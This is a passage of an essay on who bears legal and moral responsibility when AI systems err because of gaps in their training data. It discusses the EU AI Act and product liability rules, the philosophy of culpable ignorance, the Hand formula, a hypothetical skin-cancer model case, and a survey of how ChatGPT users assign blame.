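Courts usually become involved after an answer has caused a problem, but the EU's AI Act regulates the data beforehand. Article 10 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess whether someone is creditworthy. Developers must train and test these systems on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must also take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system, look for gaps in the data that would prevent compliance with the Act, and work out how to address them.

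A bank with records only of the loans it granted would have to ask whether those borrowers resemble the people its model will score.

Developers do not yet have to comply with Article 10, including its duty to look for gaps in data. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

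Article 10 also doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about birthdays. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained the models, inform companies that build on them about their abilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. The summary mainly covers what was included, so readers may still have to work out what is missing.

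European data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate, regardless of anyone's intention. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) mention a Norwegian user who asked ChatGPT about himself and received an invented story that he had murdered his children. The campaign group noyb has challenged AI companies over such inaccurate information.

Li and colleagues think that EU law relies too heavily on accuracy, and they describe American law as a patchwork with no coherent protection against hallucination. They argue that a more accurate chatbot can be more dangerous in one respect, because users trust it more and check it less. This is a good argument against treating accuracy as the only goal, but it doesn't justify leaving known gaps in the training data.

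### Who pays if a product was defective?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive, but the new one expressly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

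It is hard to prove that a model was defective without seeing its training data. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

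Manufacturers can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, although member states may restrict this defence. Because the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than what the developer knew, a developer who never compared its results for light and dark skin couldn't rely on it. That comparison uses ordinary methods.

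The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as Moffatt's, or damage to reputation such as Walters alleged.

The EU's new product liability directive may not cover every harmful answer from a chatbot, because its preamble excludes information from what counts as a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the printed newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too, and a claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that produced it. Courts will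 have to decide which argument is stronger.

### When is ignorance a fault?

Not knowing better excuses a mistake only if the person couldn't reasonably have been expected to know. In her 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance*, the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He means well and thinks the treatment is safe. But a recent issue of his medical journal had explained the danger, and he is at fault for not having read it beforehand.

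A developer can be in the same position. Suppose a company sells a chatbot to pharmacies in Iran after testing it only in English. Nobody at the company knows that the chatbot gives wrong doses in Persian, but their ignorance is a poor excuse because a few hundred test questions would have revealed the problem.

It is harder to say how much a developer should have to find out. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a rule in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, which people often write as

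B < P × L

Here B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. Skipping the precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose testing the chatbot in Persian would cost €5,000, and there is a 10% chance of injuries costing €200,000 without the test. The expected harm is €20,000, so the company should run the test if it would prevent most of that harm. But checking the birthday of every councillor in the world could cost millions and prevent very little harm.

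The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows P exactly before running the test, and injuries are hard to value in money. It also counts only the total harm, so a gap that affects a small group may not seem worth fixing, even though the people in that group bear all the risk.

Some philosophers think culpable ignorance is rare. Gideon Rosen argues that people are to blame for acting from ignorance only if their ignorance results from something they did while knowing it was wrong. On this view, a developer who never thought of testing in Persian may be blameless, because he might not have known that he ought to. Smith's doctor is also blameless unless he knew at some point that he was neglecting his reading.

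Courts avoid much of this problem by asking what a reasonable company would have done, regardless of what this company was thinking. Written rules also weaken the excuse. If a rule tells developers to test a product in every language in which they sell it, a developer who has read the rule and skips the Persian test knows he is breaking it.

### No dataset is complete

The obvious duties are to test for gaps, document them and disclose them. For documentation, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposes that whoever creates a dataset answer a standard list of questions, such as whether it is a sample of something larger, whether the sample is representative and whether any information is missing. For the bank's records, an honest answer would be that they include only people whom a loan officer accepted. A developer who buys the records could then see the problem without guessing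 how the bank selected its customers.

The main objection to such duties is that no dataset is complete, and a developer can't list facts it has never come across. If the law punished every gap, a company couldn't operate a language model without being liable for its mistakes, which is the result the judge in *Walters* wanted to avoid.

This objection is strong against a duty to have complete data, but much weaker against a duty to look for gaps. A developer can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how much is missing without knowing which facts are missing. It can also identify which languages, groups and periods its data cover badly, and test whether the model abstains when asked about things that don't exist. Article 10 allows for this because it requires data to be complete only as far as possible and for a particular purpose.

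Developers could also abuse disclosure by listing every conceivable gap and then blaming users for trusting the answers. The *Walters* decision gives companies some reason to try this, while the FTC's policy and the Munich decision give them reason to doubt that it would work. A useful disclosure is specific enough to change what someone does. Unlike "May contain errors", "Not tested in Persian" gives a pharmacist in Tehran a reason to treat an answer in Persian differently from one in English.

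Even careful developers will miss some gaps, and someone has to bear the resulting harm. One argument for strict liability is that the developer earns money from the product and can insure against its errors, while the injured person often can't. The argument against it is that developers might withdraw useful products or stop offering them for free. The EU's directive makes manufacturers pay for some physical harm regardless of fault, whereas the *Walters* decision requires fault before a company pays for a damaging statement. The difference is defensible because punishing every false statement can also discourage true ones.

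### One missed melanoma, four parties

The skin-cancer model from earlier shows how responsibility can be divided. A clinic sells a developer the 1,000 test images of melanoma, only 40 of them on dark skin. The model misses 16 of those 40 (40%) but only 5% of the rest, and the developer advertises the overall success rate of 93.6%. A pharmacy chain offers the model to customers through an app. The app classifies a mole on Amina's dark skin as harmless. She waits six months before seeing a doctor, and by then the cancer has spread.

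Most of the clinic's patients may have light skin, and the clinic did nothing wrong if it described its images accurately. It would share the blame if it had sold them as representative of all skin types.

The developer carries most of the responsibility. It already had the results and only needed to separate them by skin type to find the problem. The model missed 16 of the 40 cancers on dark skin, but would have missed about 2 if it were as good on dark skin as on light skin. Forty images are enough to reveal that gap, though fixing it would take far more. The developer could then have collected more images, made the app decline to judge dark skin, or published separate figures for light and dark skin.

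The pharmacy chain's share of the blame depends on what it knew and what it could have asked. If the developer warned the pharmacy that the model was unreliable on dark skin and the pharmacy left the warning out of the app, much of the blame moves to the pharmacy. If the developer gave it only the overall figure, the pharmacy should still have asked how the model performed for the kinds of customers it serves. Like Air Canada, the pharmacy can't defend itself by saying that the app gave the advice.

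Amina has little or no responsibility. She couldn't see the test results, and nothing in the answer suggested it was less reliable for her. She would have more responsibility if the app had clearly told her that it couldn't assess her skin and that she should see a doctor.

In the EU, if the developer put the model on the market after 9 December 2026, Amina could claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless or meant to mislead her. She would still have to show that the defect caused her harm, for example with evidence that earlier treatment would have stopped the cancer from spreading. If someone at the developer had seen the separate figures and hidden them to sell the app, the developer might also have committed fraud.

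### Whom do users blame?

In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues asked 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who is responsible for its potentially misleading answers. Just over half (50.45%) named its designers or creators, 21.36% named ChatGPT itself, 10% named users, and about 18% gave other answers. Participants who thought they very often received deceptive answers were more likely to blame the designers, while those who rarely noticed any tended to blame the company.

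Users complained most often that ChatGPT oversimplified, which 53.64% had encountered, followed by outdated information at 47.27%. Only 16.36% mentioned made-up stories. The researchers asked what participants remembered and didn't check the answers, so these figures don't measure how often ChatGPT makes each kind of error.

The participants weren't typical users either, because the researchers recruited only people who said they had already received deceptive answers from ChatGPT. They recruited them no later than early 2024, when ChatGPT's models were much weaker. The word "deceptive" may also have encouraged people to look for someone to blame, though the researchers themselves say the behaviour they studied requires no intention on ChatGPT's part.

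The one-fifth of participants who blamed ChatGPT itself may have meant that the fault lay in the software, not in how they had used it. If they meant that ChatGPT should be held responsible for the harm, their view is close to Air Canada's argument and has the same weakness, because a chatbot has no money to pay compensation and can't decide to test itself in Persian.
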